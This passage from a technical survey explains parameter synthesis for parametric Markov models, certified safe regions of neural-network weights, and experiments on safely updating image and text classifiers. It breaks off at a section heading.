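Software finds solution functions in much the same way, by eliminating one state after another. It joins each transition into a state with each transition out of it, and rescales the probabilities wherever a loop remains. The resulting formula can be enormous. If a system works only when n components with failure rates x₁ to xₙ all work, its success probability is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ). Multiplied out, this has 2ⁿ terms, or more than a billion for 30 components.

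Jansen and colleagues report that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters but only polynomially with the number of states. In practice, it also depends on how the parameters interact. For a circuit model with about 300,000 states, a tool computed a formula of 4,640 terms in about 90 seconds. For a Bayesian network (a graph of random variables that influence one another) with 200 parameters, another calculation produced about 7.5 million terms in about 400 seconds. The engineer still has to prove that the formula's value stays on the required side of the threshold throughout the region. General solvers for polynomial inequalities can do this exactly, but in practice only for a few parameters.

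Better software is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. The *existential theory of the reals* covers questions about whether there are real numbers that satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. Feasibility, meaning whether any parameter value meets the specification, is such a question. For the robot, the two equations above and the condition p ≥ 0.75 express it completely.

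The translation also works in the other direction, under mild conditions. Probabilities cannot be negative, so negative terms have to be rewritten. For example, −xy equals (1 − x)y + (1 − y) − 1, so −xy can be at least −0.3 exactly when (1 − x)y + (1 − y) can be at least 0.7. A chain can flip a fair coin and then succeed with probability (1 − x)y on heads and 1 − y on tails. The inequality can be satisfied exactly when this chain can reach its target with probability at least 0.35. A fast general method for feasibility would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly, including many scheduling and routing problems with no known fast method.

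Verifying a region is just as hard, because a region is safe exactly when it contains no unsafe value. However, deciding feasibility takes only polynomial time if the number of parameters is fixed. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Quatmann et al., 2025) points to another easy case, the *interval Markov chain*, in which each probability lies in a stated interval and the states vary independently. The general problem is hard because one unknown value can appear in many places.

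### Parameter lifting

*Parameter lifting* ignores this link between places and accepts looser bounds in return. Jansen and colleagues demonstrate it on a chain with five states, here with descriptive names:

| State | Ways out |
|---|---|
| Start | to A with probability x; to B with probability 1 − x |
| A | to Fault with probability 1 − y; to B with probability y |
| B | to A with probability y; to Safe with probability 1 − y |

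The specification requires the probability of reaching Fault to be at most 0.8 for every x from 0.1 to 0.8 and every y from 0.4 to 0.7. A higher y makes a fault less likely in state A but more likely in state B, where it keeps the system away from Safe.

Lifting first gives each state its own copy of y, so that y can be 0.4 at A and 0.7 at B. This keeps every behaviour of the original chain and adds some that the original could not have. Each copy affects only one state, so the highest and lowest probabilities of a fault occur when every copy is at one end or the other of its range. The program therefore replaces each unknown probability with a choice between its two extremes. The result is a *Markov decision process*, a chain with a choice between several sets of probabilities at each state. Efficient programs for computing the highest and lowest probability over all such choices have long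 existed.

For this chain, the worst choice is x = 0.8, y = 0.4 at A and y = 0.7 at B. It gives a fault probability of 47/60, or about 0.783, so the region is safe. When y must be the same at both states, the highest probability is about 0.629. Lifting would therefore fail to prove a limit of 0.7, even though every value in the region satisfies it.

The 2016 paper *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, which introduced the method, illustrates this looseness with a simpler example. A biased coin lands heads with probability x, so the probability of heads followed by tails is x(1 − x). If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the true probability lies between 0.24 and 0.25. Lifting lets the coin change its bias between tosses, which widens the range to between 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

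Splitting the region tightens the bounds. Lifting gives a range of 0.2 to 0.3 for x between 0.4 and 0.5, and the same range for x between 0.5 and 0.6. Ten pieces of width 0.02 are enough to prove that the probability never exceeds 0.26. Proving a limit of 0.251 takes a hundred equal pieces.

Splitting is unnecessary if each parameter has the same effect wherever it occurs. In the camera example, a higher r makes every later miss more likely, so the worst case uses the same r in every frame and the lifted bound is exact. The robot's x and y each occur in only one state, so lifting is exact there too.

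The method also covers models that already contain choices, such as those of an adversary or a scheduler. It then treats the unknown parameters as a second decision-maker, and the program has to solve a game between the two that includes chance moves.

### Covering the parameter space

Lifting decides one region at a time, so to divide a whole parameter space, a program combines it with the repeated splitting shown earlier for the car's speeds and delays. The 2016 experiments applied this combination to several standard models, with a target of 95% coverage and a time limit of one hour. The table gives results for the faster of the two configurations tested.

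| Model | Parameters | States | Regions checked | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds, an anonymity protocol | 2 | 45,421,597 | 119 | 2,935 |
| File retransmission protocol | 2 | 20,744 | 195 | 8 |
| File retransmission protocol | 4 | 1,304 | 1,251,220 | 1,597 |
| File retransmission protocol | 4 | 20,744 | – | over 3,600 |

The program merged the 45 million states into 120 before it began lifting, because most of them are equivalent, so the original number is less impressive than it looks. But the program also analyzed a model of a semi-autonomous vehicle with 1.3 million states and two parameters in 27 minutes without such merging. The number of parameters matters far more than the number of states. Adding two parameters to the retransmission protocol increased the number of regions from 195 to more than a million, even though the model with four parameters was much smaller.

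The 95% figure can mislead because it counts safe and unsafe regions together. In a larger version of the retransmission protocol with two parameters, the program proved 1.6% of the space safe and 93.8% unsafe, and left 4.6% undecided. The true safe region could therefore be almost four times the size of the part proved safe.

Choosing regions well saves many checks. A longer account from 2024, also titled *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, describes a program that first tests single values across the space, then tries to prove that the same result holds throughout rectangles where all the tests agree. Large rectangles cover the space quickly, but their proofs fail more often. The program does most of its calculations with rounded numbers, then repeats the decisive ones with exact fractions before it accepts a region.

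Splitting can stall even with one parameter. Jansen and colleagues describe a 33-state model of Herman's protocol, in which five processes flip coins to recover from a fault. Lifting covered 64% of the parameter range within milliseconds, but only 2% more in the rest of an hour. A general solver for polynomial inequalities covered at least 99% in 15 seconds. The processes' coins share a single bias, and presumably lifting gives bounds that are too loose because it treats each occurrence of that bias separately.

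Their 2022 survey recommends lifting when the links between states have little influence or when there are few parameters, "at most 15, say". Halving the range of each of 15 parameters once gives 32,768 regions, and doing the same for 30 parameters gives about a billion.

### Merging steps before lifting

The looseness in the coin example comes from lifting the two tosses separately. Heck and colleagues first merge them with a *big-step transformation*, which replaces consecutive steps that depend on the same parameter with a single step. In this example, the single step has probability x(1 − x). The program can then compute the range of that polynomial directly, which gives the exact answer, 0.24 to 0.25, for x between 0.4 and 0.6.

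Standard lifting requires probabilities that only rise or only fall with each parameter, so it could not handle the merged step, where x(1 − x) rises until 0.5 and then falls. Heck and colleagues therefore replaced the decision process with an interval Markov chain, which accepts any polynomial. In their introductory example, the true maximum is 17.5%, while standard lifting gives 29.4%. Proving a limit of 20% required at least six checks before the transformation and one after it.

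To make the tests difficult, the researchers first used an optimiser to find the worst parameter value it could. They then used their program to try to prove that no value in the region was worse by more than a small margin, which was 0.00001 in the hardest tests. On one family of models, the program with merging completed the proof for 100 parameters in two seconds without splitting the region, but without merging it exceeded the one-hour limit with five parameters. Merging also made a model with 34 parameters much faster to check. On a circuit model with two parameters, it sped up some regions and slowed others, because building the merged steps takes time. Merging works only on parts of a chain that contain no loop and depend on a single parameter, so its benefit depends on the structure of the model.

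The new method also accepts parameters that can only be 0 or 1, such as a switch that turns a component on or off. One test model, a power-management controller, had 16 switches and two continuous probabilities. Checking all 65,536 combinations of switches separately took 699 seconds. The new method took 0.62 seconds because checking one region often gave the result for many combinations at once.

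None of these chains models how long events take, so the formula counts a parcel as sorted no matter how many times the robot drops it before succeeding. van de Glind, Volk and Willemse (2026), in *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, extend lifting to models in which events happen at unknown rates and must happen by a deadline. For example, a crashed network might restart at a rate of between one and two per second and have to be back within 2 s. If the rate is r, the probability of success is 1 − e^(−2r), so it lies between 86% and 98%.

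A larger model has no such simple formula. The program divides time into short steps, treats each as a step of an ordinary chain, and adds a bound on the error from ignoring a second event within the same step. With a maximum rate of two events per second and a deadline of 2 s, steps of 0.01 s give an error of at most about 0.039, and steps of 0.001 s about 0.004. Dividing time into steps was the main bottleneck in the experiments.

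### Searching a space that is too large to cover

As with the quadrotor, searching for one safe value and then verifying only that value allows far more parameters. Jansen and colleagues report that methods that alternate between these steps can handle Markov chains with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters. If the search fails, though, a safe value may still exist.

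Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, speed up the search by simulating the chain to estimate the gradient, which is the slope of the success probability in each parameter. The optimiser uses the gradient to choose which way to move. For each simulated run, the program adds up the slope of the logarithm of every step's probability and multiplies the sum by the reward at the end. It then averages these products over many runs. In the coin example at x = 0.4, a run of heads and then tails contributes 1/0.4 − 1/0.6, or about 0.83. Such runs occur 24% of the time, so the average is 0.2, the correct slope of x(1 − x) at that point.

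They tested the method on 100 artificial chains, each with 5,000 states and 100 parameters, and allowed 100 seconds per search. It improved the reward much more than methods that calculate exact gradients, which had time for only a few steps. It isn't guaranteed to find the best value, and it proves nothing about neighbouring values. Gall and colleagues write that the best symbolic tools, which give such guarantees, "rarely scale beyond dozens of parameters". The 100-parameter result of Heck and colleagues is an exception that depends on a favourable structure.

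Random sampling can give a weaker guarantee about the whole parameter space. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs a model checker at randomly drawn parameter values and fits a simple polynomial to the results. With a chosen confidence, the polynomial is within a computed margin of the true probability on all but a small share of the space. The paper calls this guarantee "statistical rather than pointwise", because the exceptions can lie anywhere. They may include the value an engineer wants to use, so that value still needs its own check.

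The number of samples grows much more slowly than the number of regions. For 99.9% confidence and exceptions on at most 5% of the space, the standard bound requires 717 samples for a cubic polynomial in two parameters and about 206,000 for a quadratic one in a hundred. However, Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, found that the fitted polynomials could have very large coefficients and generalise poorly at the prescribed sample sizes. In their experiments they gave up the guaranteed margin by changing the fitting procedure, and checked the results on fresh samples instead. They acknowledge that exact methods, when they finish, give stronger information about a region.

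The aim is to decide how many random parameter values to test when several requirements might fail. If a violation fills 1% of the parameter space, 300 independent tests have about a 5% chance of missing it. Such testing is useful for finding faults, but 300 passed tests do not prove a region safe.

### Error rates instead of weights

Even a small neural network has far too many constants for these methods to cover by splitting their ranges. A controller for a quadrotor might take the 12 quantities that describe its state, pass them through two layers of 64 units, and produce four motor commands. This network has 5,252 constants, with 832 in the first layer, 4,160 in the second and 260 in the last. Halving the range of every constant just once would produce 2^5252 regions, a number with 1,582 digits.

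Merging steps would not solve this problem, because a network's weights are not the parameters of a Markov chain. A chain's transition probabilities must be polynomials in its parameters. The probability that the robot's network recognises a parcel depends on the weights through every layer, and on which parcels arrive and how they are lit. The model reduces all of this to x. This is enough to prove that the robot meets its target with any network that recognises at least 79% of parcels, provided that the gripper drops no more than a fifth of them, but not to show which weights achieve 79%. A network that achieves it in one warehouse may recognise only 70% in another with the same weights.

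## Proofs about regions of network weights

A very small network is enough to show how parameter synthesis works when the weights themselves are the parameters. It has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and for an input x its output is

w₂·relu(w₁·x),

where relu turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others alone. Training has set both weights to 1. The specification is that the output for the input 2 never exceeds 3.

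At the trained weights, the output is 2, so the network is safe. If both weights are positive, the output is 2·w₁·w₂, and the specification holds exactly when w₁·w₂ ≤ 1.5. The specification holds for every other pair of weights, because the output is at most zero when either weight is zero or negative.

### The maximal safe set of weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, gave the general definition. Let X be a set of inputs and S the set of permitted outputs, and write f_w for the network with weights w. The *maximal safe set of weights* is

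H = {w : f_w(x) lies in S for every x in X}.

Any subset of H is a safe set of weights. A set that has been proved to lie inside H is a certified weight region.

Training a Bayesian neural network produces a probability distribution over the weights instead of one value for each, so the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe equals the probability that its weights lie in H, the set of weight vectors whose networks meet the specification. Nobody can compute H exactly for a network of useful size. Even deciding whether a single weight vector belongs to H is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The program therefore finds parts of H. It draws a weight vector, surrounds it with a box by giving each weight a range, and tests whether every network in the box meets the specification. It keeps the boxes that pass, merges overlapping ones, and adds up their probabilities. The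 total is a sound lower bound on the probability that a drawn network is safe, because missing part of H can only make the total smaller.

When a network has many weights, the probability that they all fall inside a box can be far too small. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) considers a network with 1,000 independent, normally distributed weights and a box that extends three standard deviations either side of each mean. Each weight falls inside its range with a probability of 99.7%, but all of them do only about 7% of the time. For the 5,252 constants of the quadrotor controller, that probability is below one in a million. Adding more boxes of the same size hardly helps, because the number required grows exponentially with the number of weights.

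Their programs start each box small and enlarge it until the test fails. One of them also uses the network's gradient to stretch the box further in directions that seem to carry little danger. In the two-weight network, it would stretch the box downwards, because lowering a weight from 1 never pushes the output above 3. For a digit-reading network with one layer of 128 units, stretching the boxes this way raised the average certified probability from 26.0% to 58.4%. Batten and colleagues found an error in the 2020 code that computes the probability, and corrected it before making this comparison. The probabilities published in 2020 are therefore unreliable, but the definition of H does not depend on them.

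An engineer who chooses the weights instead of drawing them at random can ignore these probabilities. A box is still useful even if a random draw would almost never land in it, because the engineer can keep the weights inside it.

### Safe weights for an unlimited running time

H covers a single pass through the network, but a controller runs in a closed loop, where a small error can grow over many steps. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) looked for boxes of weights that keep a controller safe however long it runs. Each weight in a box may differ from its mean by at most ε, and the system may draw new weights from the box at every step.

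Whether a weight is safe can depend on how long the system runs. The rule u = −x/2 halves an error x at each step. Suppose a network with a single weight w replaces this rule with u = −w·x, so that the next error is (1 − w)·x. The error starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and the system is unsafe if the error exceeds 1 in size. At w = 2.01, each step reverses the error's sign and enlarges it by 1%. A 50-step simulation starting at 0.5 ends with an error of 0.82 and looks safe, but the error passes 1 at step 70.

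A *safe positive invariant* rules out such slow failures. It is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave. Every network in the box has to keep the system in the set at the next step, whereas the controlled invariant set that Ye and colleagues computed needed only one suitable control at each state. In the example, the errors between −1 and 1 form such a set as long as w stays between 0 and 2, because |1 − w| is then at most 1. If the mean weight is 0.5, ε can therefore be as large as 0.5.

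Lechner and colleagues represent the invariant by a second network, whose output is zero or positive for states in the set and negative for the rest. After they train it, a solver searches for a counterexample, such as a state in the set and weights in the box that together take the system out of the set. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training data and train again. Once it finds none, they enlarge ε and repeat. The solver encodes each ReLU exactly, which makes the check precise but restricts it to small networks.

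On a simplified pendulum and a collision-avoidance task with three state variables, they proved safety for ranges of up to two standard deviations around the means. Without training on the counterexamples, the first candidate failed in five of six tests. If time runs out, the algorithm returns "Unsafe", which means only that it has found no invariant. Proving that a box contains unsafe weights would need another method, which they leave to future work.

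They also propose using the box during reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. After each training step, the program moves the mean weights back into the box if they have left it, so the improved controller stays safe.

### Interval propagation

For larger networks, the usual way to test a box is interval propagation, which carries a lower and an upper bound through each layer. In the two-weight network, suppose w₁ ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 and w₂ from 0.8 to 1.2. For the input 2, the hidden unit then lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the output lies between 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 and 1.2 × 2.2 = 2.64. The output stays below 3, so the box is a certified weight region.

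| Box | w₁ | w₂ | Hidden unit | Output | Limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | met |
| Narrow | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.44 to 2.64 | met |
| Wide | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.98 to 3.38 | not proved |

Weights and unit values can be negative, so the program multiplies all four combinations of ends and keeps the smallest and largest products. For a unit with several inputs, it adds up the lower ends and the upper ends separately. Relu never decreases as its input grows, so the program applies it to both ends. The same steps work if the input is also a range, as it is for Wicker and colleagues.

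The wide box does contain unsafe weights, since the output is 3.38 at w₁ = w₂ = 1.3. In a larger network, a bound may exceed the limit just because the calculation was too coarse, so the method is sound but not complete.

### Why deep networks get loose bounds

Part of the difficulty would remain even with perfect bounds. In a chain of L weights, all equal to 1, increasing each weight by a multiplies the output by (1 + a)^L. If the output may rise by at most 50%, each weight can increase by about 22% in a chain of two, 4% in a chain of ten and 0.8% in a chain of fifty.

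Interval propagation adds its own error because it keeps the range of each unit but discards the relations between units. Suppose two units both copy the hidden unit's value, which lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always zero, but interval propagation uses only the two ranges, so it bounds the difference between −0.4 and 0.4. The following layer takes this spurious range as input and can widen it further.

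Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured the loss of precision by dividing the width of the tightest possible output range by the width that interval propagation gives. A ratio of 1 means no loss. For untrained networks without ReLU, they proved that the ratio falls with the square root of a layer's width and exponentially with the number of layers. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units has a ratio of about 0.056, so the computed range is about 18 times as wide as the tightest one. With six layers of that width, it is more than 5,000 times as wide. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) describes the same growth, which it calls an explosion, in the bounds of an untrained image network.

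Those results are for networks with fixed weights and a range of inputs. Ranges of weights are no easier to handle, because the first layer turns them into ranges of unit values, which lose precision in the same way, and every later layer adds its own uncertain weights.

Training can keep the bounds tight but reduce accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer network to classify small photographs. Training on adversarial inputs, without interval bounds, gave an accuracy of 81.2% and a tightness ratio of 0.001. Training that minimised a worst-case loss computed from intervals raised the ratio to 0.803, but accuracy fell to 63.0%.

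Wicker and colleagues also tried a more precise calculation, *linear bound propagation*, which bounds each unit by linear functions of the inputs and weights and so keeps some of the relations between units. In their tests on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, it took about five times as long and gave slightly tighter bounds.

### Boxes within boxes

A network that learns several tasks in turn often loses its ability to do the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) uses weight boxes to limit this forgetting. Its method, InterContiNet, gives each task a box inside the previous task's box.

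For a new task, the program first trains the network with its weights confined to the old box. It then gives each weight the widest range that fits in the old box. These ranges form a new box, which the program shrinks until every network in it meets a minimum accuracy. The user sets this minimum as a fraction of the accuracy just achieved. For example, if the network achieved 95.3% and the fraction is 95%, accuracy on that task cannot fall below about 90.5% during later training.

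The program computes this lower bound on accuracy one example at a time. Interval propagation gives a range for the score of each class across all networks in the box. If the lowest score for the correct class is higher than the highest score for every other class, no network in the box misclassifies the example. The share of examples that pass this test is a lower bound on the accuracy of every network in the box.

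Even with perfect interval bounds, this floor can be too low. Suppose there are two examples and every network in the box misclassifies exactly one of them, some the first and others the second. Every network then has 50% accuracy, but the floor is zero because each example is misclassified by some network in the box. In general, the average of each example's worst loss is at least as large as the worst average loss of any single network, and often larger. The method uses the looser bound because finding the network with the worst average loss would be much harder.

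Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the floor applies to the training examples. Accuracy on new data may be lower.

### Locally invariant domains

InterContiNet ties the box to a particular way of training. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, treat the region as a problem in its own right, so that it can then constrain any kind of update. They start with a trained network with weights θ and a loss φ, for which lower is better. In their experiments φ is based on accuracy, so it can be taken as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. A *locally invariant domain* for a threshold δ is a connected set R of weight vectors that contains θ and satisfies

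E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in R,

where E is the average over the population of inputs x and their correct answers y.

The maximal safe set H requires a permitted output for every input in X, but this definition limits only an average. With δ = 0.05, every network in R is wrong on at most 5% of the population, but different networks may be wrong about different inputs. If pedestrians at dusk make up 2% of a car's images, an update could make the network miss all of them without leaving R. To prevent this, an engineer has to give those pedestrians a separate specification and threshold.

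If the trained network does not meet the threshold, no such domain exists. If it does, the single point θ is already a domain, though one that allows no updates at all. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore ask for the largest:

maximise |R| subject to E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in R,

where |R| is a measure of size, such as volume. No program can search through all connected sets, so they restrict R to a simple shape, usually a box. They also replace the population by N examples, and the worst network in the box by an upper bound φ_I on the loss for each example, which they obtain by interval propagation. The problem becomes

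maximise |R| subject to (1/N)·Σ φ_I(R, xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ δ.

If a box satisfies this condition, every network inside it also has an average loss of at most δ on the N examples. The largest box the program can certify may still be much smaller than the true domain.

Their version of interval propagation stores the centre and half-width of each range instead of its two ends, which suits large matrices. A certificate takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. The bounds can be slightly wider than those found by multiplying the ends. For the narrow box of the two-weight network, the output range is 1.36 to 2.64 instead of 1.44 to 2.64.

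### The search for a large box

The program looks for the box with a *primal-dual algorithm*. It combines the size and the condition in one formula,

L = |R| + λ·(δ − (1/N)·Σ φ_I(R, xᵢ, yᵢ)),

where λ is a penalty rate that is never negative. Two kinds of step alternate. The primal step moves the ends of the ranges so as to increase L. The dual step raises λ if the box violates the condition and lowers it, at most to zero, if there is room to spare. (The update rules printed in the paper have the opposite signs, which would be right for −L.)

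In the two-weight network, let both weights vary by up to a on either side of 1, and take a as the size. The upper bound on the output is 2(1 + a)², so

L = a + λ·(3 − 2(1 + a)²).

At a = 0.1 the bound is 2.42, which is below 3, so λ stays at zero and the box grows. Once a exceeds about 0.225, the bound passes 3 and λ rises until the penalty outweighs the gain in size and the box shrinks. The penalty and the gain balance at a ≈ 0.225 and λ ≈ 0.204.

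The steps require a loss that changes smoothly, and a loss that is either 0 or 1 does not, so during the search the program uses *soft accuracy*, the average probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Soft accuracy can differ from actual accuracy. If a network with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.95 on 70 examples and 0.4 on 30, its soft accuracy is 78.5%, but it classifies only 70% correctly.

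Because of this substitution, and because the steps may overshoot, the last box may violate the original condition. The program therefore finishes with a separate check, which computes the box's guaranteed accuracy from the true 0-or-1 loss and issues the certificate for that figure. Rounding errors aside, only this check has to be sound. A poor search can return a box that is too small to be useful or has a low guaranteed accuracy, but it cannot produce a false certificate for the examples checked.

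A large box isn't necessarily useful. If each end of a range can move separately, the lower ends in the two-weight network can decrease without limit without raising the output above 3. This makes the box larger but doesn't help with a task that needs a larger weight, because the upper ends stay where they are. Similarly, in real networks the search tends to widen the ranges of weights that barely affect the output. In deep networks, loose bounds can also leave the weights in early layers almost no room to change.

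Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that boxes from early in the search often left the most room for the next task, so their program saves boxes at regular intervals and certifies each one. The user can also influence the search by freezing the weights that matter most for the old task. Given a few examples of the next task, the program can estimate which weights that task will need and give those more room.

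### Moving an update back into the region

Once the box has a certificate, the program keeps the weights inside it by projection, which moves each proposed weight that lies outside its range to the nearest end of that range. Suppose an update to the two-weight network proposes w₁ = 1.25 and w₂ = 0.95. In the narrow box w₁ may be at most 1.1, so the program reduces it to 1.1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The output for the input 2 is then 2.09.

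The proposed weights were also safe, since they give an output of about 2.38. The box covers only part of the safe set, so projection sometimes blocks harmless changes.

The proof depends only on the resulting weights, so it holds for any training algorithm and any new data, including data an attacker has chosen. Nobody needs to verify the network again after each update. The proof does not guarantee performance on the new task. A single projection at the end of training can undo much of what the network has learned, so the program usually projects after every step, which lets later steps adapt to the limits. *SafeAdapt* applies the same method to reinforcement learning.

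If the program has saved several boxes, it can project the weights onto the nearest one or onto the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch of data. If the network has learned several tasks, the weights have to stay in the boxes of all of them. The intersection of two boxes is another box, in which each weight ranges from the higher of the two lower ends to the lower of the two upper ends. This box contains the current weights as long as they also meet the new task's threshold, but after many tasks it may be too thin for the network to learn more.

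### From the examples to the population

So far the certificate covers N examples, while the definition of a locally invariant domain refers to the whole population. Chance can make a sample look better than the population from which it came. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits this effect for independent losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − β, the population average exceeds the sample average by no more than

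√(ln(1/β) / 2N).

For 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, β is 0.01 and the correction is √(4.605/2000) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. Certifying 90% accuracy in the population therefore requires at least 94.8% accuracy on the sample. With 100 examples the correction is 15.2 points, and with 10,000 it is 1.5.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also give a formula based on Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only a finite variance. It would give a larger correction here, about 9.5 points with 1,000 examples for a network that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs. If a loss has no upper limit, they clip it so that Hoeffding's inequality applies.

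The correction is stated for the network that results from one particular update, but the certificate has to cover every network in a box that the program chose using the examples. An extreme case shows that the correction does not carry over. Suppose someone labels 1,000 images "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin, and trains a large network until it reproduces every label. In a small enough box around its weights, every network also gets all 1,000 right, and interval propagation can prove it. Applied to this box, the formula would guarantee an accuracy of at least 95.2% on new images with 99% confidence. If coin tosses also decide the labels of the new images, the true accuracy is 50%.

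Hoeffding's inequality does not apply here because it assumes that the network was fixed before the examples were drawn, whereas training fitted the network to them. *Provably Safe Model Updates* calls for examples held out during training, but the algorithm in its appendix computes the box from the same task data it has just used to train the network. Even held-out examples are not enough if the search uses them, since it adjusts thousands of ranges until the box passes on those examples.

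The remedy is to fix the box first and then draw fresh examples for the final check. For each fresh example, the program records a worst-case loss of 0 if interval propagation proves that every network in the box classifies it correctly, and 1 otherwise. These losses lie between 0 and 1, and they are independent because the box does not depend on the fresh examples. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to their average. If 30 of 1,000 fresh examples have a loss of 1, then with 99% confidence the population average of the worst-case loss is at most 3% + 4.8% = 7.8%.

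On each input, the loss of any network in the box is at most the worst-case loss, so the network's population error rate is also at most 7.8%. This bound holds for all networks in the box at once, however many weights they have. It holds even for a network selected later using the fresh examples, because the inequality between losses is true for every network in the box and every input.

The argument depends mainly on fresh data. Once the box is fixed, the network in it with the highest true error rate is fixed too, and a bound on that network's error rate would cover all the others. Nobody knows which network that is, but the worst-case loss gives a bound without identifying it.

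The confidence level applies to only one such check. If a box fails, the engineer cannot adjust it and treat the same examples as fresh for another test. The engineer can test several boxes on one sample by fixing them all beforehand and dividing the permitted chance of error among them. For ten saved boxes and a total chance of 1%, each box gets 0.1%, and the correction for 1,000 examples rises from 4.8 to 5.9 percentage points.

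## Experiments with training inside a certified weight region

A certified box is useful only if the network can still learn inside it, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report both the accuracy on new tasks after training inside the box and the accuracy that the box guarantees on old tasks.

### Digits and photographs

The Split-MNIST test divides a standard collection of handwritten digits into five pairs, each with one odd and one even digit. A small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer learns the pairs one after another. After each pair, the program computes a box, intersects it with the earlier boxes, and confines further training to the intersection. The researchers drew new pairs for each of 100 runs.

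The test comes in three versions. In the easiest, the network also receives the pair's number, so it only has to choose between two digits. In another, it only has to decide whether a digit is odd or even. In the hardest, it has to identify the digit among all those seen so far, without knowing which pair it came from.

The researchers compared training inside the box with established methods that give no guarantee. *Elastic weight consolidation* penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and *learning without forgetting* penalises changes in the network's outputs. In the easiest version, all the continual-learning methods learned new pairs and kept the old ones. In the other two, average accuracy fell as the pairs accumulated. Training inside the box was competitive with the other methods in the hardest version, and it retained the first pair better than they did in the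 odd-or-even version.

The certified accuracy is lower than the measured accuracy because it has to hold for the worst network in the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues plot this gap but don't give figures for it. A narrow gap can also result from a box that is too small. The earlier method InterContiNet had tight bounds in these plots because its boxes had collapsed, which left the weights almost no room to change.

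If accuracy on the current pair stays below a target of 65%, the program draws 200 stored examples of each earlier task, computes a new box around the current weights, and trains again. It may do this up to seven times per task in the hardest version. With a store of 15,000 examples, the method outperformed A-GEM, which also uses stored data. But a certificate based on 200 examples is weak. Even if the examples were fresh, which repeated draws from the same store are not, the accuracy guaranteed by Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence would be 10.7 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

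On two tasks, the method took 43 s on average, compared with 16 s for ordinary training and 70 s for InterContiNet. The paper attributes most of the extra time to computing the box, but that computation took only 13 of the extra 27 s. The rest presumably comes mainly from moving the weights back into the box after every training step.

The Split-CIFAR10 experiment repeats the test with small photographs, over 15 runs. Each task pairs an animal with a vehicle, such as cats with trucks or frogs with ships. The researchers took ResNet18, an image network already trained on other photographs, and trained all of it on the first pair. They then retrained only the classifier at its end, and the box covers only that part. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a box around all of ResNet18's layers would be wide enough to be useful.

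### Classifiers on top of language models

The language experiments use the same arrangement. A language model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a single linear layer turns the embedding into a class. The language model never changes, and the certificate covers only the linear layer. Fine-tuning the language model would change every embedding, and the certificate would no longer apply.

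One task was to detect hate speech. For each of five embedding models, from OpenAI, Alibaba and other companies, the researchers trained a linear layer on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. They computed boxes for the layer, then retrained it inside those boxes on each of five other collections. The other task was to classify texts as negative, neutral or positive. For this, they trained the layer on English texts and then adapted it to other languages.

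The hate-speech guarantee concerns *balanced accuracy*, the average of a classifier's accuracy on hateful comments and on harmless ones. A classifier therefore can't score well by calling everything harmless. Using balanced accuracy also makes the guarantee harder to extend to new comments. If only 100 of 1,000 comments are hateful, half of the score depends on those 100, and the sampling correction for them is about 15 points.

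Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that the boxes gave non-trivial guarantees on the original task, which they call "conservative" but large enough to be useful. Accuracy on the new collections was sometimes slightly lower than the baseline and sometimes equal or higher. However, the baseline in the hate-speech plots comes from only one of the five embedding models, M2-BERT. A layer on a different model may beat it because the embedding is better, so the comparison does not show how much training inside the box reduces accuracy.

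There is a gap between certified and measured accuracy here because the box contains worse networks than the trained one, and because the bound assumes the worst network separately for each text. Loose interval bounds do not contribute to the gap, since interval propagation is exact for each text with one linear layer and a fixed embedding. Each class has its own weights, so a single network in the box can give the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest.

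A small calculation shows how much room such a layer has. Suppose an embedding has 1,024 entries, each of size 1/32, and there are two classes. If every weight can move by a in either direction, the lead of the correct class can shrink by

2 · a · 1,024/32 = 64a.

A text on which the correct class leads by 0.64 stays correctly classified if no weight changes by more than 0.01. If only 17.5% of the weights may change, each of them can change by up to about 0.057 for the same lead.

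### Freezing weights that the next task does not need

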